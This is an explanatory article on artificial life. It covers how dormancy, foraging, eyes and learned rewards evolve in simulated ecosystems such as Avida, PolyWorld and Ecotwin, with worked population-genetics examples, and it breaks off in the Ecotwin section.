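# Behaviour nobody programmed in artificial life: how dormancy, predation and signalling evolve in simulated ecosystems

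## What artificial ecosystems are and what counts as unprogrammed

An artificial ecosystem is a simulated world in which many creatures compete for resources, reproduce with variation and die. *Evolution of an Adaptive Sleep Response in Digital Organisms* (Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria, 2007) describes one in which the only resource vanished for a growing part of each simulated day. In most populations, the creatures evolved to sleep through the shortage. The experimenters had supplied instructions for sleeping but had not programmed when to use them.

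It is not entirely clear whether that behaviour counts as programmed, because the designers supplied the act but evolution determined when it happens. Most cases in the field involve a similar mix of design and evolution.

Artificial life researchers study living systems by building simulations, robots or synthetic biochemistry that share some of their properties. Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist, named the field in 1986 and organised its first conference at Los Alamos the next year. Researchers tend to write simple rules for individuals, let a population run, and look at what the whole does. Langton thought this bottom-up approach essential. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, quote his 1989 view that an artificial-life model has no rules for global behaviour, so anything above the level of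 the individual programs is emergent. That standard is very easy to meet. In 1994 the biologist John Maynard Smith dismissed some of the field's work as "fact-free science".

### Programs that copy themselves, and agents with networks

Two kinds of creature are common in artificial ecosystems. The first, a digital organism, is a computer program that copies itself with errors and competes with other programs for processing time, energy or space. The second is an agent with a simulated body and a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections turn what the agent senses into what it does. The program or network that turns a creature's senses into actions is its controller.

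Avida, a software platform in use since 1993, is the standard example of a world of self-copying programs. Each organism sits in one cell of a grid and consists of a genome and a virtual processor. Beckmann and colleagues describe the genome as a circular list of simple instructions. The processor has three registers (slots that hold one number each), two stacks that store more numbers, and a pointer that marks the next instruction to run. Some instructions move the pointer, so an organism can loop or branch.

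An Avida organism must copy itself. It allocates space at the end of its genome, copies its instructions into that space one at a time, and divides. The copying is deliberately error-prone. In the sleep experiment, each copied instruction had a 0.75% chance of mutating, and each replication had a 5% chance of losing an instruction and a 5% chance of gaining a random one. The 0.75% rate alone would change slightly more than half the copies of a 100-instruction genome. The offspring takes half of the parent's energy and lands in a random cell of the grid, replacing any organism already there. Because replacement is random, a lineage lasts only if it copies itself at least as fast as the others.

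How fast it copies depends on energy:

metabolic rate = energy ÷ number of instructions an organism can run before its energy is gone

The experimenter fixes the ratio of metabolic rate to energy, so an organism with twice the energy has twice the metabolic rate. An organism with a higher metabolic rate gets a larger share of processor time and so produces more offspring.

Organisms gain energy by completing small logic tasks. One task, "and", requires an organism to read two binary numbers and output a third that has a 1 wherever both inputs have a 1. No single instruction does this, but an organism can do it by applying the instruction "nand", which gives the opposite result, to the two inputs and then applying it again to the result paired with itself. The experimenters' handwritten solution takes nine instructions, and an evolving population starts without it.

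A run is one complete simulation. Every run in the sleep experiment began with the same ancestor but a different seed, the number that fixes the random events, so each run unfolded differently. Experimenters repeat runs to find out whether a behaviour appears reliably or appeared only once. In a guide to Avida, Ofria and Wilke cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's conditions for evolution, which are replication, variation and competition. An Avida population meets these conditions, so on his account it really does evolve, even though it is artificial in other ways.

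PolyWorld, which Larry Yaeger described in 1993, is an early simulated world whose creatures have neural networks. They can eat, mate, fight, move, turn, focus their vision and light themselves up. These seven actions are built in, meaning that the designer supplies them but leaves their use to evolution or learning. Particular neurons drive each action, and the genome sets traits such as body size, strength, top speed and the rough layout of the network.

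Channon and Damper argue that networks are much better material for evolution than code, because changing one instruction in a working program will almost certainly break it, whereas a network tends to degrade gracefully. In 2000 they thought this brittleness ruled out long-term evolution of programs. The sleeping organisms evolved in code seven years later, so brittleness did not prevent programs from evolving a useful response to their environment. That one experiment on sleep does not show whether code can keep producing new behaviour over very long periods.

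### Scores, survival and reward

A fitness function is a score, written by the designer, that decides which creatures reproduce. The usual genetic algorithm scores every candidate, breeds from the high scorers by mixing and mutating their genomes, and discards the low scorers. Survival selection uses no score. Creatures that survive and copy themselves become more common, and what they need to survive changes as the other creatures change. The physicist Norman Packard called these two processes extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation; Channon and Damper prefer "artificial" and "natural" selection.

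They object that a score can select only for what it specifies, and that for interesting behaviour the specification may be the hard part. They cite Zaera, Cliff and Bruten, who failed in 1996 to evolve schooling in simulated fish and concluded that writing a score that captures schooling can be at least as difficult as designing a good controller by hand.

In learning, a reward is a number that a creature receives during its own life and learns to increase. It differs from selection because it changes the individual rather than the make-up of the population. The Avida literature uses "reward" differently, for the energy an organism gets when it finishes a task. That energy makes the organism run faster, but the organism learns nothing from it.

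So Avida is a mixed case. No score ranks the organisms, but the experimenters did choose to reward logic operations. They asked for organisms that can compute "and", but not for organisms that sleep through the shortage. PolyWorld is also mixed, because Yaeger used a makeshift fitness function at the start of a run until the population could maintain its numbers by mating.

### The emergence test

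By the late 1990s researchers were calling almost anything striking on the screen "emergent". In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test to certify when the word applied, modelled on Turing's test for intelligence. Their 1999 journal article, *Design, Observation, Surprise!*, describes the test more fully and takes its title from the test's three parts.

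The designer describes local interactions between components in one language, L1. An observer who knows the full design describes the running system's behaviour in another language, L2. The system passes the test if L1 and L2 differ and the observer is surprised because the causal link between the design and the behaviour is not obvious. Since people are easy to astonish, the test depends on how hard that link is to explain after the observer has thought about it, rather than on the observer's first reaction.

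Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white cells, produces a pattern that counts as unprogrammed. On a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left; on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right. After many moves it starts to lay down a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. Nothing in the two rules resembles this pattern. A robot's wall-following does not count, even though its designer never gave it a category for "distance from the wall". The robot had two behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, and anyone who knows both can work out what they will do together.

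Flocking is hard to classify. Craig Reynolds's simulated birds of 1987 steer by three rules: avoid crowding neighbours, match their heading, and stay near them. The flock they form parts around an obstacle and closes up again behind it. Ronald and colleagues grant that this was a clear case of emergence when it was new, and that one could now say it no longer qualifies because computer graphics has made the technique familiar. They accept that the diagnosis can change even though the simulated birds have not, because it depends on the sophistication of the observer.

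That may be tolerable for a social label, but it is a poor basis for comparing experiments across forty years, since older results will tend to look less emergent just because they are well known.

### Weak emergence

The philosopher Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, leaves the surprise view out of his classification of emergence because its basis is subjective. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he had already proposed a criterion that does not depend on an observer. It applies to a system made of small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from moment to moment and external conditions that include the starting arrangement. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the conditions but can be derived only by simulation, that is, by stepping through the changes. This does not depend on human ignorance, because even an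 ideal calculator would have to take the steps, though she would take them faster.

He calls this "weak" to distinguish it from strong emergence, in which a whole has causal powers that its parts cannot explain. He finds no evidence that science needs strong emergence, and it is hard to see how it could occur in a program whose every event follows from its rules. Weak emergence is also narrower than what he calls nominal emergence, which covers any property that a whole can have but its parts cannot, such as being a circle.

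His simplest example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three live neighbours. One arrangement of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads into a disordered pattern. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, inside a region of 51 by 109 cells. More generally, no algorithm can decide for every Life pattern whether it will settle, because one can build a universal computer out of Life patterns and no algorithm can decide for every computation whether it will halt.

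Bedau's other example, Packard's model, is closer to an ecosystem. Agents gather a resource on a grid, and their genes encode how they respond to what they sense nearby. Earlier work had found that populations did best with mutation rates near a band between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Bedau and a colleague then gave each agent a gene for its own mutation rate. No rule in the model specified how the rates should change over time. They fell over the generations until they clustered around that band. When the experimenters scrambled every living agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333, the average rate rose sharply, then fell as the population recovered.

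It seems right to call that weakly emergent, but the support is weaker than for the Game of Life, where Bedau can cite a theorem. For Packard's agents, he can cite only their complex interactions and the fact that nobody knows a shortcut to simulating them, though one might exist. The same is true of most artificial ecosystems.

Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that needing a simulation is not enough for weak emergence. The large-scale state must also be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than the full detail can capture it. The R pentomino shows why one might add this requirement. The exact scatter of its cells at step 700 may be as hard to derive without simulation as its final size, but nobody would call that scatter a behaviour.

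### Three degrees of unprogrammed behaviour

Even with that repair, weak emergence does not separate what the designers supplied from what evolved, and most of the disputes are about that distinction. Here, unprogrammed behaviour means behaviour that is in neither the creatures' initial code nor the designer's stated score, though the designer may have supplied its parts. It comes in degrees. The ordering below, a working device rather than an established classification, is based on how much the designer left open.

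In the first degree of unprogrammed behaviour, the designer supplies an action and its timing evolves. The sleeping organisms in Avida are an example, because the experimenters had added instructions for sleeping, sensing the resource and reading the time.

In the second degree, creatures combine supplied actions into behaviour with a new function. Yaeger reported fleeing and following in PolyWorld, where the only built-in actions for movement are moving and turning. A clearer example is an older experiment from 1987, in which Sannier and Goodman placed food in two "farms" with opposite seasons. A farm became less productive if the creatures had either stripped it or neglected it. Each genome held only rules for stepping in one of eight directions, depending on where food lay nearby. According to Channon and Damper, two ways of life appeared. "Farmers" stayed put, while "nomads" combined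 these single steps into a migration around the world that brought them to each farm in its summer. When the experimenters tested each group without the other, farmers managed alone, but nomads needed farmers to keep the farms from being neglected between visits.

In the third degree, organisms evolve a new use for something the designer provided for another purpose. In Tierra, Thomas Ray's world of self-copying programs, a program finds parts of its own code by searching memory for matching patterns. Parasites evolved that used this search to find and run a neighbour's copying routine.

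This order does not measure difficulty. Channon and Damper point out that one flipped bit in the ancestor's code is enough to make a Tierra parasite, while one of the evolved Avida sleepers used a loop of five instructions. How far a behaviour is unprogrammed also depends on how coarse the supplied actions are. If the designer supplies an "attack" action, only its timing and target are left to evolve, whereas creatures that can only move and eat must evolve an attack by combining those actions.

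The fitness function needs to be checked as well as the code. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, classify obstacle avoidance and wall following in evolved robots as emergent, and note that designers usually write the fitness function in the language of observation, L2. If a designer scores a robot for avoiding obstacles, the way it avoids them may well be a surprise, but the avoidance itself does not count as unprogrammed because the designer selected for it.

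Specification gaming, in which a creature scores well under the rules as written without doing what the designer wanted, is harder to classify. Channon and Damper would exclude at least some of it. When a solution exploits an unnoticed property of the simulated body, they attribute the novelty to the observer's ignorance rather than to evolution. The definition of unprogrammed behaviour given above is looser and includes such exploits, because the designer specified the score but not how to achieve it.

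## How selection without a score shapes behaviour

When no score ranks the creatures, the rules of the world and the other creatures in it determine which ones leave offspring. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated world where this is fairly easy to follow, because a few rules govern the whole life cycle.

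The world is a grid of land and water, and its agents need water, biomass and energy. Water flows downhill, and biomass, the material of the agents' bodies, stays where it falls. Neither ever leaves the world. Energy grows slowly on loose biomass and disappears when an agent uses it. Each agent goes through the same cycle at every time step.

1. It senses its own age, health and stores, and the resources in its cell. In some experiments it also has a compass, or sees the seven-by-seven patch of cells around it.
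2. Its network turns these readings into a probability for each built-in action, and the agent takes one action at random according to those probabilities. It can rest, turn left or right, step forward, eat one of the three resources, attack or reproduce.
3. It pays for the action in energy and water. Resting costs the least energy.
4. If it chose to eat, and the resource is there, a fixed amount moves into its stomach, which has a limited capacity.
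5. If it chose to reproduce, and has enough to spare for a child's body and first stores, the child appears directly behind it. The child's network is a copy of the parent's with a small random number added to each weight.
6. If it has overspent a resource, its health falls quickly. Age also does a growing amount of damage, so well-fed agents die too.
7. When its health reaches zero it dies, and everything it carried drops into its cell, where other agents can eat it.

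This cycle sorts agents without comparing them with one another. An agent that uses more than it gathers dies early, while one with a surplus can reproduce several times. Biologists call the number of offspring fitness. Here fitness is a result of the simulation, and no code calculates it to choose parents.

The rest of the selection comes from competition with other agents. Every living body holds a fixed amount of biomass and the total never changes, which limits the number of agents. Once the population is near that limit, an agent can build a child only from biomass that others have dropped or failed to reach. Bejjani and colleagues saw this limit when they started populations of between 128 and 8,192 agents in worlds of the same size, and all of them reached a similar number within 50,000 steps. When they raised the share of cells that began with biomass from a sixteenth to a half, the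 average peak population rose from 1,608 to 5,353. A designer who doesn't use a score therefore still has a good deal of influence through the resource rules.

Running the world without resets also matters. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) had already evolved agents without rewards in a smaller world that they never reset. Some agents changed their behaviour with the density of food and the presence of others, and the population size oscillated, as it often does in nature. They argue that the usual practice of resetting the world and its population after each trial would have prevented this, because it cuts the feedback between what creatures do to their surroundings and how their descendants evolve.

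### How a small advantage spreads

A short equation describes what such a cycle does to a mutation. Let p be the share of the population that carries it, w_m the average number of offspring that a carrier leaves, and w̄ the average for the whole population. The share in the next generation is then

p' = p · w_m / w̄

As an illustration, take a population of 1,000 in which one creature has a mutation that gives it a 5% reproductive advantage. It leaves 1.05 offspring on average where the others leave one. The population average is 0.001 × 1.05 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.00005, so after one generation the mutation's share has gone from 0.001 to about 0.00105. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5% each generation. It starts at 1 to 999, and the two groups are equal when 1.05 multiplied by itself t times reaches 999:

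t = ln 999 / ln 1.05 ≈ 142 generations

Little changes visibly for most of that time. About 1.1% of the population carries the mutation after 50 generations, and about 11.6% after 100. Someone watching the screen might well report a sudden change of behaviour towards the end, although the mutation's advantage stayed constant.

The equation describes averages, but a single mutant's line can easily die out by chance. If offspring numbers vary randomly around a mean of 1.05, following a Poisson distribution, the mutant has a 35% chance of leaving none. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that in a large population, a single mutant with a small advantage s has a chance of roughly 2s of eventually taking over, which here is 10%. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports a test of this estimate, with 200,000 simulated introductions into a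 population of 250,000 for each value of s. The results matched Haldane's estimate when s was small and fell below it as s grew.

*Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the fuller version of the rule, which divides 2s by the variance in offspring number. That variance is close to 1 in the textbook model. It is higher in a world where a few creatures leave most of the offspring, so a good mutation is even more likely to vanish there. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* explains that the equation for p' becomes a good guide only after the carriers have become fairly numerous.

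A mutant that is better than everything around it still disappears about nine times in ten. Two worlds with the same rules and ancestors can evolve differently because a mutant happened to survive its first few generations in only one of them.

Population size matters because more births give the favourable mutation more chances to occur. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that it turns up once in 100,000 births and that one mutant in ten escapes early loss. With one birth per creature per generation, a mutant that lasts would take about 1,950 generations on average to appear in a population of 512, but only about 122 in a population of 8,192. Small populations are also more likely to die out before one appears.

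These calculations use a fixed advantage of 5%. In an ecosystem the advantage changes, because the value of a way of feeding depends on how much food the other creatures have left uneaten.

### The Ecological Game

Researchers who train several learning agents together often describe the world as a stochastic game, which consists of a set of agents, the possible states of the world, a distribution of starting states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the present state and all the agents' actions. Bejjani and colleagues replace the reward function with a population function, which records which agents are alive in any given state and who their parents are. They call the result an Ecological Game. The population function only lists births and deaths that the transition rule has already produced, so it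 is not a score.

Each agent has its own network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, which are random in the founding population and do not change during the agent's life. The network has no memory, so an agent reacts only to what it senses at that moment. The largest experiments used more than a million cells and held over 60,000 agents at once.

*Genesis* (2026), which presents another platform for evolution without a fitness function, claims that no earlier work had studied empirically what happens when the fitness function is removed completely. These experiments and those of Hamon and colleagues appear to contradict that claim.

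### Learning to fetch food from the land

Bejjani and colleagues ran populations of agents on a map called Beach, some with a compass that showed which of four directions an agent faced and some without. The agents' ability to feed on dry land and get back to water depended heavily on the compass.

In a typical run on a 256 by 256 grid, where agents had no compass, all those that began on land had died from lack of water by step 5,000, while those in the water multiplied. Occasionally one wandered ashore, failed to find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on land. By step 50,000 these deaths had nearly doubled the loose biomass there. By step 125,000 almost all biomass was on land, out of reach of the agents in the water, and the population starved. The last agent died at around step 185,000.

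A run in which agents had a compass began in much the same way, with biomass piling up ashore and the population shrinking. But some agents used the compass to drift into the corners of the map, where they were relatively safe. Around step 150,000, some began to walk inland, eat and walk back to the water, a behaviour Bejjani and colleagues call mining. By step 200,000 the miners had cleared the beach, and the population lasted the full two million steps.

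The designers supplied the compass, the actions of turning, stepping and eating, and a map on which a fixed direction leads back to the water. They did not program the round trip or any reward for making it. Mining therefore belongs to the second degree of unprogrammed behaviour, like the nomads' migration between the two farms. Its advantage grew as agents that could not mine died ashore and left food there, and it must have shrunk once the miners had eaten most of that food.

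A network without memory can manage a return journey, possibly because the agent's stores of water and biomass stand in for memory. A rule such as "head inland when short of biomass, head for the sea when short of water" needs only present readings, all of which the agents had. This explanation is a guess, because the evidence covers the behaviour of whole populations, not how individual networks worked.

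To count cases, Bejjani and colleagues defined a mining event as a fall of at least 10% in the loose biomass on dry land from its highest point so far. They ran each combination of world size and compass four times. The per-seed results give these counts, out of four runs each:

| World size (cells) | Starting agents | Compass: mined | Compass: died out | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
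|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

One of the smallest populations mined and later died out, which is why the compass columns in the last row add up to five. The largest worlds without a compass were exceptions, because no population in them died out and only one mined. These populations may have needed more than two million steps to collapse. Without a compass, populations lasted between 110,000 and 185,000 steps on the 256-cell-wide grid and between 280,000 and 1,085,000 on the 512-cell-wide grid.

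The 10% threshold is also less comparable across world sizes than it looks. In the largest worlds, the compass populations barely passed it, removing only 11% to 16% of the loose biomass on land. In the smallest worlds, the two populations that mined removed 78% and 85%. Perhaps much of the land in a large world is too far from water for a return trip.

Four runs per case is not many, so Bejjani and colleagues also analysed 192 runs at two world sizes. They estimated the rates at which populations died out and mining appeared, each among the runs where that event had not yet happened. Populations in the 512 × 512 world died out at 0.04 times the rate of those in the 128 × 128 world, and having a compass multiplied the extinction rate by 0.03. Mining appeared about six times as fast in the larger world and about 35 times as fast with a compass. The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval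 of 14 to 89, but even a 14-fold increase is large. The effects on extinction and mining are hard to separate, because a population that dies out early has no further chance to evolve mining.

### Why identical worlds diverge, and why large ones do better

The four compass runs on the 256 × 256 grid had identical settings, but mining began at different times, between step 50,000 and step 145,000. Even reusing a seed did not reliably reproduce a run. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these differences grow over many steps until the runs diverge. Bejjani and colleagues therefore rely on patterns across several runs.

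Bejjani and colleagues also asked whether a large world is more reliable only because it averages out the luck of many small ones. They divided the same total number of cells and starting agents among 4 large worlds, 16 medium ones or 64 small ones. With a compass, mining evolved in all 4 large worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones. It was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out. They conclude that scale changes the ecological dynamics themselves.

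The test rules out simple averaging, but rare mutations would produce much the same result without any new kind of dynamics. If mining has a one-in-four chance of evolving in a small world, it has about a 99% chance of evolving somewhere in sixteen such worlds joined together. Miners can then spread to the other regions, which they cannot do between separate simulations. They can also resettle a region where the local population has died out.

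Bejjani and colleagues also suggest that a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, so different kinds of agent coexist for longer and evolution explores more alternatives. Their experiments on network size are consistent with this but do not prove it. Populations with very small networks all died out on the 256 × 256 grid but consistently mined on the 512 × 512 one.

On the 256 × 256 grid, populations that began with 128 agents mined as often as those that began with 8,192, because both soon reached the number that the resources could support. Populations in richer worlds, which supported more agents throughout, mined more consistently and died out less often. Populations died out at both a tenth and ten times the standard mutation strength, and at the lower strength they failed to develop new behaviour.

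The shape of the land affected how often populations mined. On the 512 × 512 grid, populations with a compass mined in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only two of four around a lake and three of four along a channel. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that agents on the island and the isthmus can always get back to water by walking straight east or straight west, while those around the lake or along the channel have no such simple rule. Populations without a compass mined in three of the four island runs, so the compass is not necessary there, presumably because walking straight in any direction on an island leads to water.

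Sight changed how agents foraged in open water. On a map called Ocean, at the same grid size, agents that could see the cells around them spent about 26% of their actions on moving and 53% on eating, compared with 42% and 40% for agents without sight. Their populations averaged about 16,300, compared with 7,300. Agents with a three-by-three view had results much closer to those of agents without sight, and a nine-by-nine view was hardly better than a seven-by-seven one. Better foraging is the most obvious explanation for the larger populations, but sighted agents also attacked less often, so some of the difference may come from fewer killings.

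### Eyes that evolved under a score

Selection with a score can produce equally striking results. *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025), a study from Lund University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, evolved agents whose genes set the number and position of their eyes and how many light receptors each eye has. The population began as random variations on an agent with one eye and one receptor. In each generation the agents learned a task from scratch, and a search algorithm used their scores to choose the next 16 sets of genes.

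One group of agents had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. Another had to tell a "food" sphere from two similar-looking "poison" spheres. The food score gave an agent 1.5 points for each unit of distance it gained towards the food, 10 points for reaching it, minus 10 for reaching poison and minus 2 for touching a wall. The maze score was similar, but rewarded distance from the starting point and had no poison penalty.

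After 50 generations, most of the maze agents had seven eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each. The food agents had two eyes facing forward, with 225 receptors each. The researchers ran each experiment five times with different seeds.

In a further experiment on the food task, the researchers kept this layout and let only the pupil evolve. It narrowed almost to a pinhole, which sharpened the image but let in little light. After 30 generations, they also let an optical element in front of the receptors evolve. Fitness dipped at first because random shapes scattered the light. Over later generations, the element became slightly convex and then developed into a focusing lens, and the pupil widened again.

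Neither score includes a term for eyes, sharpness or lenses, so the layouts and the lens count as unprogrammed, although the designers supplied every part that evolution could build them from. Finding food and getting through the maze do not count, because the scores rewarded them. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that they "code the desired function through fitness" and leave the form to evolution.

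The publicity was less precise. Lund University's *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision* says the creatures developed sight although they "weren't given any instructions", then describes the tasks the researchers gave them. In the same text, Dan-Eric Nilsson, a Lund biologist and co-author of the study, says more precisely that nobody told the computer how the visual system should come about. He also says that compound eyes appeared, as in nature. In the journal article, some early maze agents had them, but most ended up with eyes like those of the Strepsiptera, an unusual group of insects whose eyes have several receptors in each unit. Tiwary and colleagues think typical compound eyes lost out because the simulation omitted some of the effects that favour them in real animals.

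A score makes cause and effect easier to trace. Tiwary and colleagues could change the task, keep the starting agent the same and see which eyes resulted. Bejjani and colleagues had no task to change, so they changed the senses, the land and the size of the world. Selecting by score also kept the population from dying out, because the search algorithm produced 16 new agents each generation however badly the last ones had done. In the compass analysis, which had no score, 135 of the 192 populations died out.

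## Creatures that also learn, and the rewards they inherit

The agents that mined the beach did not learn, so their behaviour could change only from one generation to the next. In many artificial ecosystems, creatures also learn during their lives, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely after it leads to reward and less likely after it does not.

Learning adds a layer between selection and behaviour. Selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but a creature cannot sense how many descendants it will have, so its reward has to measure something else, such as energy or the taste of food. The creature may also fail to do what the reward favours, because it has learned badly or not yet learned much. Any two of these can therefore differ: what selection favours, what the reward measures and what the creature does.

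Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that successful learning can work against evolution when the reward doesn't match what selection favours. Their agents decided for themselves when to mate, and learning could change how inclined they were to do it. With a reward based on energy, they lost their inclination to mate, presumably because mating used energy and brought none back. The researchers then added a reward that mating always produced, which they compared to an orgasm. With both rewards, learning kept poorly adapted agents alive where evolution alone led to extinction.

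Designers often choose a reward that stands in for survival. *Combining Evolution and Learning in Computational Ecosystems* (Strannegård, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes artificial animals whose only goal is to keep needs such as energy and water satisfied. The paper treats any benefit to survival, reproduction or parenting as a possible side effect. That seems right, because such benefits depend on the world as well as on the animal.

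### A taste for sweetness

Suppose a creature's only reward is the sweetness of what it eats. At each time step, it eats one item and uses 3 units of energy. At first the world contains berries and roots. Later a new fruit appears.

| Food | Sweetness | Energy gained | Net energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry | 8 | 6 | +3 |
| Root | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| New fruit | 9 | 1 | −2 |

The creature keeps an estimate of how rewarding each food is and corrects it after every taste:

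new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. While there are only berries and roots, the creature learns to prefer berries and gains energy. An observer might well conclude that it is trying to survive.

When the new fruit arrives, the creature's estimate for it starts at zero, but it occasionally samples unfamiliar food. With α at 0.5, four tastes raise the estimate to about 8.4, above the 8 it expects from berries. From then on it mostly eats the new fruit, and if it has 20 units of energy left, it starves after ten such meals. With α at 0.1, it would need 21 tastes to change its preference. The faster learner therefore switches to the harmful fruit sooner, while a creature born with a fixed preference for berries would be fine. AI researchers call a similar failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently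 pursues a wrong goal in new conditions.

Selection could repair the reward if creatures inherited different versions of it. Let each creature's reward be s × sweetness + e × energy gained, where its genes set the weights s and e. It prefers berries to the new fruit if

8s + 6e > 9s + e, or 5e > s

A creature therefore survives the change if its weight on energy is more than a fifth of its weight on sweetness. Before the new fruit appeared, every creature with positive weights preferred berries to roots, so the ratio between the weights did not affect survival. Whether the population survives the change depends on which weights its members happen to have at the time.

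### Ackley and Littman's inherited evaluations

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) let evolution determine the reward, to find out whether creatures could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Their world is a grid with plants to eat, carnivores, walls, and trees for shelter. Each creature has two single-layer neural networks.

The evaluation network turns what the creature senses into a single number rating how good its situation is. The genome sets this network's weights, which stay fixed for life. The action network turns the same input into a move in one of four directions. The genome sets only its starting weights, and learning then changes them.

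1. The creature moves, and the evaluation network rates its new situation.
2. The learning rule compares this rating with the one from the step before.
3. If the rating has risen, the rule makes the last move more likely in that situation. If the rating has fallen, it makes the move less likely.
4. The rule repeats the correction several times, so that the creature gets more out of one experience.

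A creature whose evaluation network gives high ratings near plants can learn to walk towards food, though nobody programmed it to value food. If the network gives high ratings near carnivores instead, the creature will learn to approach them just as efficiently and will probably leave no offspring. Selection therefore acts on the ratings through the behaviour that creatures learn from them.

Ackley and Littman compared creatures that both evolved and learned with others that only evolved, only learned, kept fixed random weights or walked at random. Populations that both evolved and learned survived to the end of the simulation more often than those that did only one. They also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it prospered for a while but eventually died out.

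Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that the original paper gives no variance estimates, confidence intervals or significance tests for this famous comparison, and does not report the learning rates. They rebuilt the world, chose the missing settings themselves, and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population. They stopped a trial at 2,000 steps if any creatures were still alive.

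| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Trials that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The combination of learning and evolution came first again, though only about 6% ahead of learning alone. Surprisingly, populations that evolved without learning came last, slightly behind populations that wandered at random, possibly because 2,000 steps is too little time for selection to make up for the damage that mutations do. These figures come from the new version, which uses new settings, so they don't show how large the gaps were in the original.

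It is also odd that learning alone did so well, because without inheritance no lineage could improve its evaluations. Perhaps just changing direction when things get worse helps, even if the creature's measure of "worse" is rather arbitrary.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo repeated the comparison, replacing the networks with short lists of "soft" if-then rules, which apply by degrees. Mean survival was 1,277 steps with learning and evolution, 1,149 with learning alone and 1,013 with evolution alone. The order was the same as before, and agents with rules outlived those with networks in all three conditions. This is some evidence against Channon and Damper's preference for networks over code, although soft rules are less brittle than the programs they had in mind.

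### How inborn behaviour can replace learning

Learning can help evolution even when children inherit nothing that their parents learned. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) explain the mechanism in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. The idea dates back to 1896 and is often called the Baldwin effect, after one of its originators.

If a behaviour works only when 20 yes-or-no settings in a creature's network are all correct, a random genome has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. Without learning, a genome with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so selection can't favour genomes that are closer to the solution.

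When the genome fixes only some of the settings, the creature can guess the others during its life. If ten are fixed correctly and ten are open, each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing the set, and a creature that makes 1,000 random guesses succeeds about 62% of the time. With eleven fixed correctly and nine open, it succeeds about 86% of the time, so the genome closer to the answer now leaves more offspring. Hinton and Nowlan conclude that in difficult searches of this kind, one learning trial can help evolution almost as much as producing and testing a whole new organism.

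Guessing takes time, and wrong guesses can be harmful. If the world stays the same, selection keeps favouring creatures born with more of the behaviour, until they hardly need to learn it.

In a design like Ackley and Littman's, the inherited evaluations could then start to drift. Suppose creatures are now born with a tendency to run from carnivores. A mutation that stops the evaluation network from responding to carnivores does its bearer very little harm, because the action network already makes it run. Such mutations can accumulate over generations. The population looks as well adapted as before, but its members could no longer learn to avoid carnivores if they had to.

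Learning limits this drift. If a mutation makes the evaluation network rate carnivores highly, every escape lowers the rating, and learning gradually weakens the inborn tendency to flee. Selection will remove the mutation if learning does this damage before the creature reproduces. Indifference to carnivores can therefore spread much more easily than attraction to them.

Populations die out for many reasons, so the extinction of a long-lived one does not show that its evaluations drifted. A better test compares how quickly the genes for the evaluation and action networks change. Selection removes most mutations in genes that still matter, while genes that no longer matter change at close to the mutation rate. If the evaluation genes began to change faster just as change in the action genes slowed, drift would be the obvious explanation.

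### Ecotwin's deer, copepods and goats

Ecotwin, an ecosystem simulator built on the Unity game engine, adds reflexes to a similar design. In *The Ecosystem Path to General AI*, Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues (2021) give each animal three networks. The happiness network does the job of Ackley and Littman's evaluation network. The policy network chooses actions and learns throughout life. The reflex network does not learn and can override the policy network.

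For each possible action, the reflex network outputs −1 to block it, 0 to allow it or 1 to force it. The policy network adds 1 to the action it selects, and the animal carries out every action whose total is above zero. If a lamb's policy network selects inhaling while its head is under water, a diving reflex outputs −1, so the total is 0 and the lamb does not inhale.

The reward is the change in happiness:

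reward(t) = happiness(t) − happiness(t − 1)

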